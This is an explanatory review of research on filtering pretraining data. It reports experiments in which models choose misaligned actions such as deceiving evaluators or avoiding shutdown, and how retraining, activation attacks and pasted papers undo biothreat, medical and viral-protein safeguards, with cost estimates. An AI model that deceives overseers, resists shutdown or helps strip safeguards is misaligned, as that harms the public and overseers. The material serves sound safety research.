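Web text also describes how AI systems behave, from film villains to research on deceptive models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. The team, which includes Kyle O'Brien, compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, using the unfiltered biothreat model as the baseline. For one model, they filtered out text about AI, which removed about 9% of pretraining documents. For the other two, they kept the unfiltered text and added about 1% machine-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

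Each of the test's 4,174 scenarios offered two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving an evaluator or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

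| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing between two options would produce 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence that web text makes models prefer misbehaviour. The filtered model's results are more informative, because they suggest that the rest of the corpus gives a model some preference for the harmless action and that ordinary writing about AI weakens that preference. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, including on the textbook scenarios. Combining the two worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

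All four models then went through identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model, so the advantage from pretraining persisted. Without that instruction, the rate for the model trained on good examples was 13%, slightly higher than before post-training. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a rate of 15%, so a developer may not need to repeat all of pretraining. Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by two to four points.

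After post-training, the model trained on bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment. But when they added the bad examples only late in training, misalignment stayed higher after post-training, so the benefit isn't reliable.

This post-training did little to oppose what the models had learned about AI. Its safety data mostly covered misuse and toxicity, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with the documents a model has learned from. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to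 a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning decisions were replaced with ones that favoured profit over the charter.

Both versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. They had the same knowledge of the rules but applied them very differently, so a developer who checked only what the model wrote about its principles would have missed the change.

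The documents also raised compliance less for rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. When fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven rules, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without giving examples of anyone following them. Baines and colleagues used an invented task and a short instruction-training stage, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial models. But their results show that a tendency from pretraining can survive neutral post-training and still be overridden by a few contrary examples.

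### How far the distinction holds

Filtering can change the tendencies of base models. Longpre and colleagues' filters reduced toxic output, the clean model in the 4chan experiment was less toxic than the others before treatment, and filtering out text about AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 points. The failures appeared when researchers measured models after post-training or under attack. The apparent conflict with biothreat filtering is therefore partly due to when each team measured its models, since O'Brien and colleagues' main results are for base models without instruction training.

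There is still good reason to expect filtering to control behaviour less well than knowledge. A model can't recall a measurement that a filter removed from its corpus, but it can learn the common words and hostile tone needed for an insult from novels, court reports and arguments about football. No practical filter could remove everything that contributes to a tendency to insult people.

There is less support for the other half of the proposal, that filtering works because the relevant documents are few. Medicine made up about 18% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus, and filtering it out still lowered exam scores to around chance. Precision may therefore matter more than rarity. Skills such as programming or persuasion fall between the two categories because they combine specific knowledge with general habits. Some Rust ability remained after a 97% cut, which suggests that filters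 would weaken such skills without removing them.

The studies also differ in model size, corpus and tests. Those in which filtering backfired after post-training used models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and measured toxicity or compliance, while the biothreat study used a model at least four times as large and measured correct answers. A direct test would filter both a body of facts and a tendency out of the same corpus, train models of the same size, and give them the same post-training and attacks. None of these studies did that, so the distinction between facts and tendencies remains a plausible conjecture about why the results differ.

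## Which lasts longer when the weights can be changed?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which may undo its safeguards even if the user doesn't intend it. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore what a safeguard removed or suppressed. In direct comparisons, filters have been more tamper-resistant than post-training methods. But by current estimates, someone who already has suitable data could undo any filter tested so far with less than $100 of computing.

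### Retraining on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's forget domain. Some of these papers were sources for the test's questions, so the training material was very close to the test. Each model was trained on the papers twice, for a total of 10,000 steps (weight updates) and 305 million tokens. They did this four times for each model and averaged the results.

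The filtered models resisted retraining for longer than the unfiltered models with circuit breaking. The team estimates that filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as existing post-training safeguards. The filtered models may still have learned something from the papers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a later study, describes the same experiment as showing that up to 10,000 steps of retraining restore the lost performance. The 10,000-step figure is therefore better read as roughly the point where the protection runs out than as an amount of retraining that leaves it intact.

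The test was also unusually long. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to draw dual-use biology knowledge out of models with safeguards, and the longest ran for 3,000 steps. None of the ten used more than 64,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 160,000 in the new test. These figures are the full lengths of the tests, and many of the earlier safeguards failed well before the end.

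The two kinds of safeguard differed most clearly when the team retrained the models on unrelated WikiText articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The circuit-broken models must therefore have had the knowledge all along, as the held-out-facts test also showed for other unlearning methods. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping the disruption that circuit breaking added, so the disruption can fade as the weights change. A company that trains a circuit-broken model on its own documents could remove the safeguard without knowing it.

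Filtering did worse in one test, which altered the models' internal activity, not their weights, to draw out correct answers. On multiple-choice questions, this method worked surprisingly well against the filtered models, and circuit breaking with adversarial training resisted it better. On cloze questions, the filtered models resisted it better. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the alterations raised multiple-choice scores through general tricks for choosing among four options. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this method and perhaps slightly more resistant to retraining. No combination withstood retraining followed by a prompt that contained the relevant passage.

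O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the effect of filtering last longer by teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the biothreat papers with errors, making one version with errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert and another with very obvious ones, and mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data. Retraining seemed to restore multiple-choice scores slightly more slowly, but the false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' biothreat scores. The researchers suggest that even false biology familiarized the models with the subject enough to help them guess. They also suspect that because each paper was rewritten separately, the errors contradicted one another and the models never learned a consistent false account.

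### Unlearning against three kinds of filter

Rathi and Radford compared their filters with the unlearning method RMU by measuring how much retraining on medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For each model, they used the training settings that let it reach that level fastest.

At 1.8 billion parameters, RMU took the least retraining to undo. Document filtering, the kind that O'Brien and colleagues used, took 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, token filtering with loss masking took 3 times as many, and token filtering with removal took 13 times as many. The paper's headline claim that filtering is ten times as robust as unlearning therefore applies only to token filtering with removal.

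RMU looked like the strongest safeguard before retraining, when the RMU model's loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with token removal. That loss fell steeply within a few steps of retraining, while the losses of the filtered models fell more gradually. The steep fall suggests that RMU had only disrupted knowledge the model still had. A developer who compares safeguards only by how badly the models perform before retraining could easily choose the less durable one.

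### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Developers of biological AI models often release the weights and rely on filtering to limit misuse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, tests how well the filtering works.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, much as an ordinary language model learns from text. The models in this study follow a design called ESM-2. They are trained to predict hidden letters in a protein from the letters on both sides.

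Researchers can use the same predictions to estimate what a mutation would do. They hide one position in the chain and compare two probabilities:

mutation score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid)

If the model gives the original a probability of 0.4 and the replacement 0.01, the score is about −3.7, which suggests that the mutation would probably harm the protein. The researchers compared the models' rankings of mutations with rankings from laboratory measurements, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. They also tested whether the models' internal activity showed which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

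The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Their filter had an advantage over filters for web text because the database records which organism each protein comes from. The broadest version of the filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11%.

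Filtering worked selectively, and its effect grew with model size. From the smallest model size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, correlation rose by about 0.23 for both, and the filtered model's loss stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size.

The effect varied greatly between virus families. Among families with enough test proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the 3-billion-parameter model's rise in loss. They were also the family on which the unfiltered models did best, and the only one for which the researchers could be confident that the 3-billion-parameter model's mutation predictions got worse. Filtering can only remove performance that a model would otherwise have had, and these models were fairly weak on most viruses even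 without filtering.

The team then retrained the filtered models on the proteins it had removed. The table shows how much computing each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. An exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations and costs about $3.30 at the study's prices. The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | ExaFLOPs to restore prediction of hidden letters | Cost | ExaFLOPs to restore prediction of mutations | Cost |
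|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | under 0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–24 |

Retraining slightly worsened the models' predictions for non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on these proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 while closing a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral ones. A restored 3-billion-parameter model also behaved almost exactly like the unfiltered one when the team trained both on laboratory measurements, so the recovery seems real and not limited to one test.

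Training on non-viral data restored some of the lost performance. When the team trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The same training improved the unfiltered model, whose correlation ended 0.091 higher than the filtered model's. This differed from the effect of WikiText on circuit breaking, since the filtered model seems to have learned something general about mutations, and it didn't regain everything it had lost to filtering.

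Scale, which supplies data for AI training, worked with universities and safety groups to test filtered open-weight models such as Evo 2, a commercial-scale model that reads DNA. It reports that harmful knowledge may also persist in the hidden layers of these models after filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. But this kind of test is weak evidence of how much a filter achieved unless an unfiltered model is tested for comparison. The protein study makes the same point about an earlier experiment that retrained Evo 2 on viral genomes. That study's own pairs of models provide much better evidence because they differ only in their training data.

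The protein study used one model design, with one training run for each combination of size and filter. It measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and the researchers note that nobody has yet worked out how the two are related.

### The price of a retraining run and the price of data

The protein team also estimated that repeating one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs would take about 10 hours on one H200, a chip used in AI data centres, and cost $50 at $5 an hour. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' own records. Pretraining one of their models on 550 billion tokens took 15,632 chip-hours on similar hardware, so 305 million tokens should take about 9 hours.

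This estimate suggests that some descriptions of the original result are too strong. In a University of Oxford announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they concede that 10,000 steps is not very much and that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

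They argue that the real obstacle is expert data. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they expect that collecting good training text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous text should be even harder to assemble than WMDP's safer substitute. The protein team accepts part of this argument, since its $50 estimate assumes a suitable dataset already exists. It adds that some people may lack the skill to retrain a language model.

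The $200,000 is a poor estimate of the cost of the data alone, because it also covers writing thousands of test questions in three fields. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much the effort put into a dataset affects retraining. A smaller or less carefully chosen dataset might restore much less knowledge, or nearly as much, and no experiment has tested this by varying the quality of the data.

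Even so, the need for data is probably the best argument for filtering over post-training. Training on harmless text was enough to undo circuit breaking, so an attacker doesn't need expert material to remove that safeguard. Teaching a filtered model the missing subject requires text about it. The filter may be a serious obstacle if that text is rare or secret, even when the training takes little computing. But if the text is public, as most protein sequences are, the filter adds little more than the computing needed to train on it.

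This also gives a reason to control dangerous data as well as models. In the protein study, filtering out some virus families mostly affected predictions for those families, which suggests that a model can't easily make up for missing data by learning from related viruses. Restricting a small collection of data could therefore have a lasting effect on what models can do, at least with viruses whose sequences aren't already public.

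### Training against a subject during pretraining

Filtering removes text but gives a model no signal about what it should be bad at. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether adding such a signal would make the effects of filtering last longer. Their method, DETER, removes medical documents from the corpus, then uses some of them to train the model in the opposite direction.

In ordinary pretraining, each step changes the weights to lower the loss on the next batch of text. Leaving out the adjustments that practical training software makes, the rule is:

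new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on retained text)

The gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After every 50 ordinary steps, DETER adds one suppression step with the sign reversed:

new weights = old weights + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

The suppression steps make the model worse at predicting medical text. The multiplier c sets the strength of suppression, and was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. These steps used the most medical of the removed documents, which contained 5% of the corpus's tokens. Ordinary training between the steps can repair most of the accidental damage to other subjects.

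Glarou and Jaggi then retrained each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions, averaged over three retraining runs.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with document filtering |
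|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that was already filtered, so their figure is for both safeguards together. This is why RMU appears to do better than document filtering here, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite. Adding unlearning to the largest filtered model raised the amount of retraining needed by about half, a small gain compared with that from suppression during pretraining.

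The two studies also differ on how much longer token filtering lasts than document filtering. Rathi and Radford's ratios imply that token removal withstood nearly nine times as much retraining as document filtering at 1.8 billion parameters. In the newer study, the ratio was 1.5 at 521 million parameters and 2.2 at 1.03 billion. Model size may explain part of the difference, since the ratio grew with size in the newer study, but the two teams also removed different amounts of text.

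Suppression did modest damage outside medicine. In the largest model, it raised the loss on correct answers by 4.09 on medicine, 0.59 on biology and 0.16 on general subjects, compared with the unfiltered model. Document filtering alone had raised it by 1.27, 0.44 and 0.03, so most of the extra damage was in medicine, as the researchers intended.

Optimisers, the programs that turn gradients into changes to the weights, keep running averages of recent gradients. DETER keeps one set of averages for ordinary training and another for suppression. When the team used a single set for both in a 224-million-parameter model, loss on medical papers rose by 25 instead of 8, but the model became easier to retrain. It withstood 2.5 times as much retraining as filtering alone, compared with 3.4 times for the model with separate averages. Its loss on biology text also rose by 54 instead of 2. Nearly all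 the extra medical loss vanished within the first few retraining steps, much as it had with RMU in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

Suppression can start later in pretraining than filtering and still work. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became about ten times less effective if it began 40% of the way through pretraining. At 521 million parameters, a model with suppression starting at 60% withstood 16 times as much retraining as one with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when suppression started at the beginning. But the late start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, and its advantage in durability was less than in smaller models.

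Glarou and Jaggi also compared reversing the gradient with six more complicated ways to suppress medical knowledge, such as training the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens. Simple reversal gave the best balance between durability and general performance. In their smallest model, suppression without a filter also increased the amount of retraining needed to recover the knowledge, but combining suppression with a filter worked better. Without a filter, ordinary training steps keep teaching the knowledge that suppression steps try to remove, and a larger model might have room to keep it despite the suppression.

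DETER has not yet had a hard test. Two million tokens of retraining is only 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining, and would cost about 4 cents at the protein study's prices. Every model in the study reached the unfiltered model's loss. The results show that developers can do better than filtering alone, but the amount of retraining needed is still small even after a twentyfold increase.

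### Why the amounts differ so much

The largest filtered model in Glarou and Jaggi's study needed 100,000 tokens of retraining, while O'Brien and colleagues report resistance to about 300 million. Both studies used document filters, but their figures differ by a factor of 3,000. The table adds the protein study's largest model for comparison. The compute figures for the medical models are rough estimates that assume six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

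| Safeguard and model size | What counted as recovery | Retraining tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat filter, 6.9 billion | Correct answers to test questions | up to 305 million | 0.06% | about $50 |
| Viral protein filter, 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | up to about 1.4 billion | under 0.5% | $47–79 |
| Medical filter, 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | under 1 cent |
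| Medical filter with suppression, 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 2.09 million | 0.01% | about 4 cents |

The definition of recovery probably explains most of the difference between the medical and biothreat results. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. A model could learn how medical papers are written from that much text, including their headings, stock phrases and common terms, but not the whole of medicine. Those features make up much of the text in a paper, so the loss falls quickly. WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts, many of which might appear in only a few of the papers a model is trained on.

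The medical target is also easier to reach because the comparison model, which learned its medicine from educational web pages, got no extra training on PubMed. The filtered model was retrained on the same kind of paper as the test used, so adapting to the style could make up for missing knowledge. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in their unlearning study by giving the original model the same retraining before comparing scores.

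Glarou and Jaggi's results show that loss on medical papers and performance on medical questions can recover at different rates. They retrained their largest suppressed model for about eight times as long as it had taken to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, but it was still worse at predicting correct answers to medical questions than the model with filtering alone after the same retraining. Someone who wanted the model to answer questions would therefore need more text than the table suggests, though the study doesn't establish how much more.

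Model size and training length account for some of the rest. O'Brien and colleagues' model had nearly seven times as many parameters and was trained on 27 times as much text, so its unfiltered version had more knowledge for a filtered one to recover. As a share of pretraining, the two results differ by a factor of about 110. The teams also measured to different points, Glarou and Jaggi to when a model caught up, and O'Brien and colleagues to the end of their test at 305 million tokens.

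The filters are harder to compare. The medical filter removed a larger part of the corpus, which should have made recovery slower. But medicine is a broad subject, and training on almost any medical paper helps a model predict others, whereas the biothreat filter targeted specialised facts. Scoring the same retrained models on both loss and exam answers, at several sizes, would show how much each of these differences matters.

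A developer who wants to know whether a model can help someone do harm learns more from the number of tokens needed to restore correct answers than from the number needed to restore loss. But loss is often the only practical measure for comparing two safeguards on small models, because exam scores may stay near chance throughout. Loss is a reasonable basis for ranking DETER above filtering, but it is a poor predictor of the resources an attacker would need.

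### Does recovery cost more in larger models?

Rathi and Radford report that larger models need less retraining relative to their pretraining to recover, and that this ratio falls faster with size for RMU than for filtering. But the protein study found that larger filtered models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring recovery as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, in proportion to their parameters, while the protein team gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. If recovery took a million tokens at every model size, it would be a shrinking share of pretraining as models grew in the first study and a constant share in the second.

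Glarou and Jaggi's figures for document filtering show how much the choice of measure matters. Their largest model had nine times as many parameters as their smallest. Between the two, the retraining needed for recovery changed as follows:

- as a share of pretraining tokens, it fell about twelvefold
- in tokens, it fell by about a quarter
- in arithmetic operations, and therefore in cost, it rose about sevenfold

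Larger models take more computing to restore even when they need slightly less text, because each token takes more computing. The same experiment can therefore support the claim that larger models are easier to restore or that they are harder, depending on whether the measure is text or computing.

This doesn't fully remove the disagreement. In the protein models, the number of tokens itself rose, from roughly 0.3–0.5 billion at 150 million parameters to over 1 billion at 650 million. The researchers had expected it to fall because larger models learn more from each token. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind the unfiltered model, which outweighed the faster learning. In the medical models, the two effects roughly cancelled out with filtering alone, but with suppression the number of tokens rose fivefold between the smallest and largest models.

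The protein team suggests that the growing cost of restoration could become a real obstacle for much larger models. In its tests, increasing model size twentyfold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, raised the cost of restoring the model's basic predictions by about 30 to 80 times. If that trend continued, restoring a protein model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost between $10,000 and $70,000, which might stop a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. This projection is based on only three model sizes of a single design. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for a language model with more than 7 billion parameters.

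## What can filtering not prevent, and what have developers chosen?

A user can give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks without retraining it, by pasting a paper into the prompt or letting the model find the paper with a search tool. This works on both closed and open-weight models, and it is one reason Anthropic relies mainly on safeguards other than filtering to prevent weapons misuse.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

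O'Brien and colleagues measured this with their 1,000 open-book questions, each paired with the abstract of a biology paper. They told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions that experts could answer without the abstract and that non-experts would find hard without it but trivial with it. A model that does much better with the abstract is therefore taking the answer from it.

Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models much worse at the same questions, even though the prompt contained the answers, and models with both safeguards also did poorly. Filtering only keeps facts out of the weights, whereas circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any biothreat text, including an abstract.

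The models with both filtering and circuit breaking stopped resisting when the researchers retrained them and then supplied the abstract. Retraining undoes the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplies information that the filter removed. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, so an attacker with an open-weight model might need only the right paper, which would be much easier to get than expert biology text on the whole subject.

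The open-book test is easy, though, because each abstract is a single paragraph and Claude wrote the question to fit it. Someone planning an attack would have to find the relevant documents among thousands and notice where they conflict. A model that has learned no virology might search for the wrong terms or misread what it finds, much as Rathi and Radford's filtered models thought a question about colds was about temperature. The test shows that filtered models can still use a passage about the missing subject, but not that a filtered model with a search tool is as useful to an attacker as an unfiltered one.

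### Could a person search instead?

Much of the text a filter removes is still on the web. O'Brien and colleagues accept that search tools may make filtering less effective where harmful information is easy to find. They also cite work by Yu and others, who found that models often fail to behave safely when they can retrieve documents.

They reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing for single facts, but less so for a task that draws on many documents, because a model can read hundreds of papers in several languages and pick out the few relevant paragraphs, which would take a non-expert months. A filtered model that can find a protocol should still be worse than an unfiltered one at explaining why a step failed, but the difference will shrink as models get better at doing their own research.

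The reply also matters less for a company that runs a model on its own servers, because the company controls the search tool and can block certain pages or check the results before the model receives them. The user of an open-weight model, however, can connect it to any tool.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a closed model's ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage. A provider could filter virology out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and connect the database only for vetted researchers. The weights would hold none of the sensitive material, and the provider could update or withdraw it without retraining the model. But a model that looks up every fact may reason less well about a subject than one that has learned it, and the open-book questions were too simple to measure this.

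### Anthropic's case against filtering for weapons

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. Wei acknowledged the appeal of a model that couldn't help with a dangerous subject even if someone jailbroke it or stole its weights.

Wei said it was hard to decide which text to remove. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do, and removing more had mixed results. Anthropic might have got better results with further research, but Wei thought this would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would have made the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic wasn't sure that the reduction in risk was worth the loss.

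Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models used tools to do research and depended less on what they had learned. Anthropic had tried filtering "this kind of data" too, but the filtering didn't provide enough assurance against misuse.

Anthropic instead relies on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check what users ask and what the main model writes, and block material that a written set of rules forbids. Wei's main argument for them was that when someone finds a new jailbreak, or the company starts to worry about a new kind of threat, it can update a classifier without pretraining the main model again.

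Wei limited the conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. The balance could be different for subjects with little legitimate use outside a small field, such as papers on how to monitor and contain AI systems that might try to evade oversight. Most users would lose almost nothing if developers removed those papers.

Wei was asking whether filtering reduces dangerous knowledge enough for the company to rely on it, so this account is compatible with the more favorable result that Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in 2025. Their filter reduced measured dangerous knowledge by 33% with no significant loss on harmless tests, but it left the other two thirds in place, in a model that knew little to begin with. A filter can have a clear effect in an experiment and still leave a much stronger model able to help someone cause harm.

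### O'Brien's replies

Kyle O'Brien, replying in a personal capacity, welcomed Wei's account but thought it left out too much to settle the matter. It gave no figures for how much dangerous or harmless knowledge the filters removed. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several steps, whether its tests resembled exams or long practical tasks, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

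These details could change the result. O'Brien's own team had found that the choice of replacement text has a large effect on harmless knowledge. When they replaced the removed documents with extra general biology, most of the damage to nearby subjects disappeared. If a developer replaces virology papers with ordinary web pages, the model loses some of the surrounding biology along with the dangerous facts, and the developer may blame the filter for a loss that better replacements would have prevented. O'Brien argued that his team's models showed how a developer might reduce dangerous capabilities while keeping a university-level understanding of biology.

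That evidence comes from models with 6.9 billion parameters, and mostly from questions about facts. Wei was describing Anthropic's models, which are far more capable. A model that reasons well can do more with the general biology a narrow filter leaves in, so both accounts could be accurate. The best test would be a study of filtering that compares models of several sizes on practical tasks. O'Brien wanted to run one but lacked the computing power, and hoped Anthropic would publish any results it had.

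Another participant in the discussion objected that even if a filter removed a subject perfectly, a model could still find the information online. The developer would then need to monitor the model or train it not to help, and a developer who could do that reliably wouldn't need the filter.

This argument depends mostly on the word "reliably". Suppose a classifier misses 2% of harmful requests, and a filtered model can usefully answer only a quarter of the ones that an unfiltered model could. If the two safeguards fail independently, the share of requests that get useful help falls from 2% to 0.5%. They won't be fully independent, because a user skilled enough to get past the classifier may also know which papers to paste into the prompt, but filtering can still reduce the useful help that such users get.

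O'Brien's strongest point is that someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the kind of classifier that Anthropic can put between the user and Claude. Wei's reasons for choosing classifiers therefore don't apply to developers who release their models' weights, so O'Brien and Wei disagree less than it first appears.

### What developers have reported

O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that have mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. Their published descriptions don't give precise details of what the companies removed, how they chose it, how much they removed or how they tested the result. One expert interviewed for Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) attributed this secrecy to competition and copyright concerns.

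The same article quotes the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to the card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, using the filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI had therefore used the same filters on a closed model with other safeguards and on an open one that anybody could retrain. The quoted passage doesn't indicate how well the filters worked. O'Brien wrote in 2025 that the positive findings from his team and Anthropic were hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI, and called for more open research.

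Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 gives an idea of what "enough" means to a developer. The company released the model in May 2025 under stricter precautions, called Safety Level 3, because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. A participant in the discussion of Wei's post wrote that Anthropic had filtered some weapons text out of the model's training data, hoping to keep it below that level, but couldn't show that it had succeeded. According to the same participant, Anthropic later concluded that keeping more capable models below the level would mean removing too much biology and chemistry.

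To show that a model stays below a threshold of this kind, a developer needs evidence that it can't provide significant help. This is harder than showing that filtering has an effect, and a fall in a multiple-choice score isn't enough.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most detailed recent figures from a developer come from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the biothreat models have. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the company's comments quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

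Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training, though the company hadn't set out to teach it this. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material mixed in with general text in the annealing data and to some security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

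It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code it chose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's scores, including one for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

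| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The scores appear to come from a very small test, since all four match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18). If the test did have 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the security data was removed, which could easily be due to chance. The released model would trail DeepSeek's by one task. Maier welcomes the comparison as a rare one and concludes that the removal had a measurable but limited effect, though even "measurable" may be too strong with so few tasks.

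The improvement over Kimi K3 is much too large to be due to chance. On the same assumption, the new training added 12 solved tasks when it included security data and 10 when it didn't. Most of the gain in hacking ability therefore came from material that a security filter would leave in.

There are two plausible explanations, and these scores can't distinguish between them. The first is that a better programmer may also be a better hacker, because exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, running experiments and fixing what fails. The second is that the filter was applied late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. Better general skills may have let it use knowledge that K3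 had used poorly. Applying the filter from the start of pretraining might have had a larger effect, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiment on late filtering.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence about filtering the whole corpus. It is better evidence about a filter that a developer adds to a later stage because repeating pretraining would be too expensive. Even if such a filter works as the developer expected, the released version of a strong model can still be far more dangerous than its predecessor.

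Moonshot argued that open weights help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and that capabilities should spread gradually. It didn't aim for a harmless model, but said the released model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard is relative to other models, so it permits more dangerous releases as those models improve. The test also measured the model as Moonshot released it, and anyone with the weights can train it on security tasks again.

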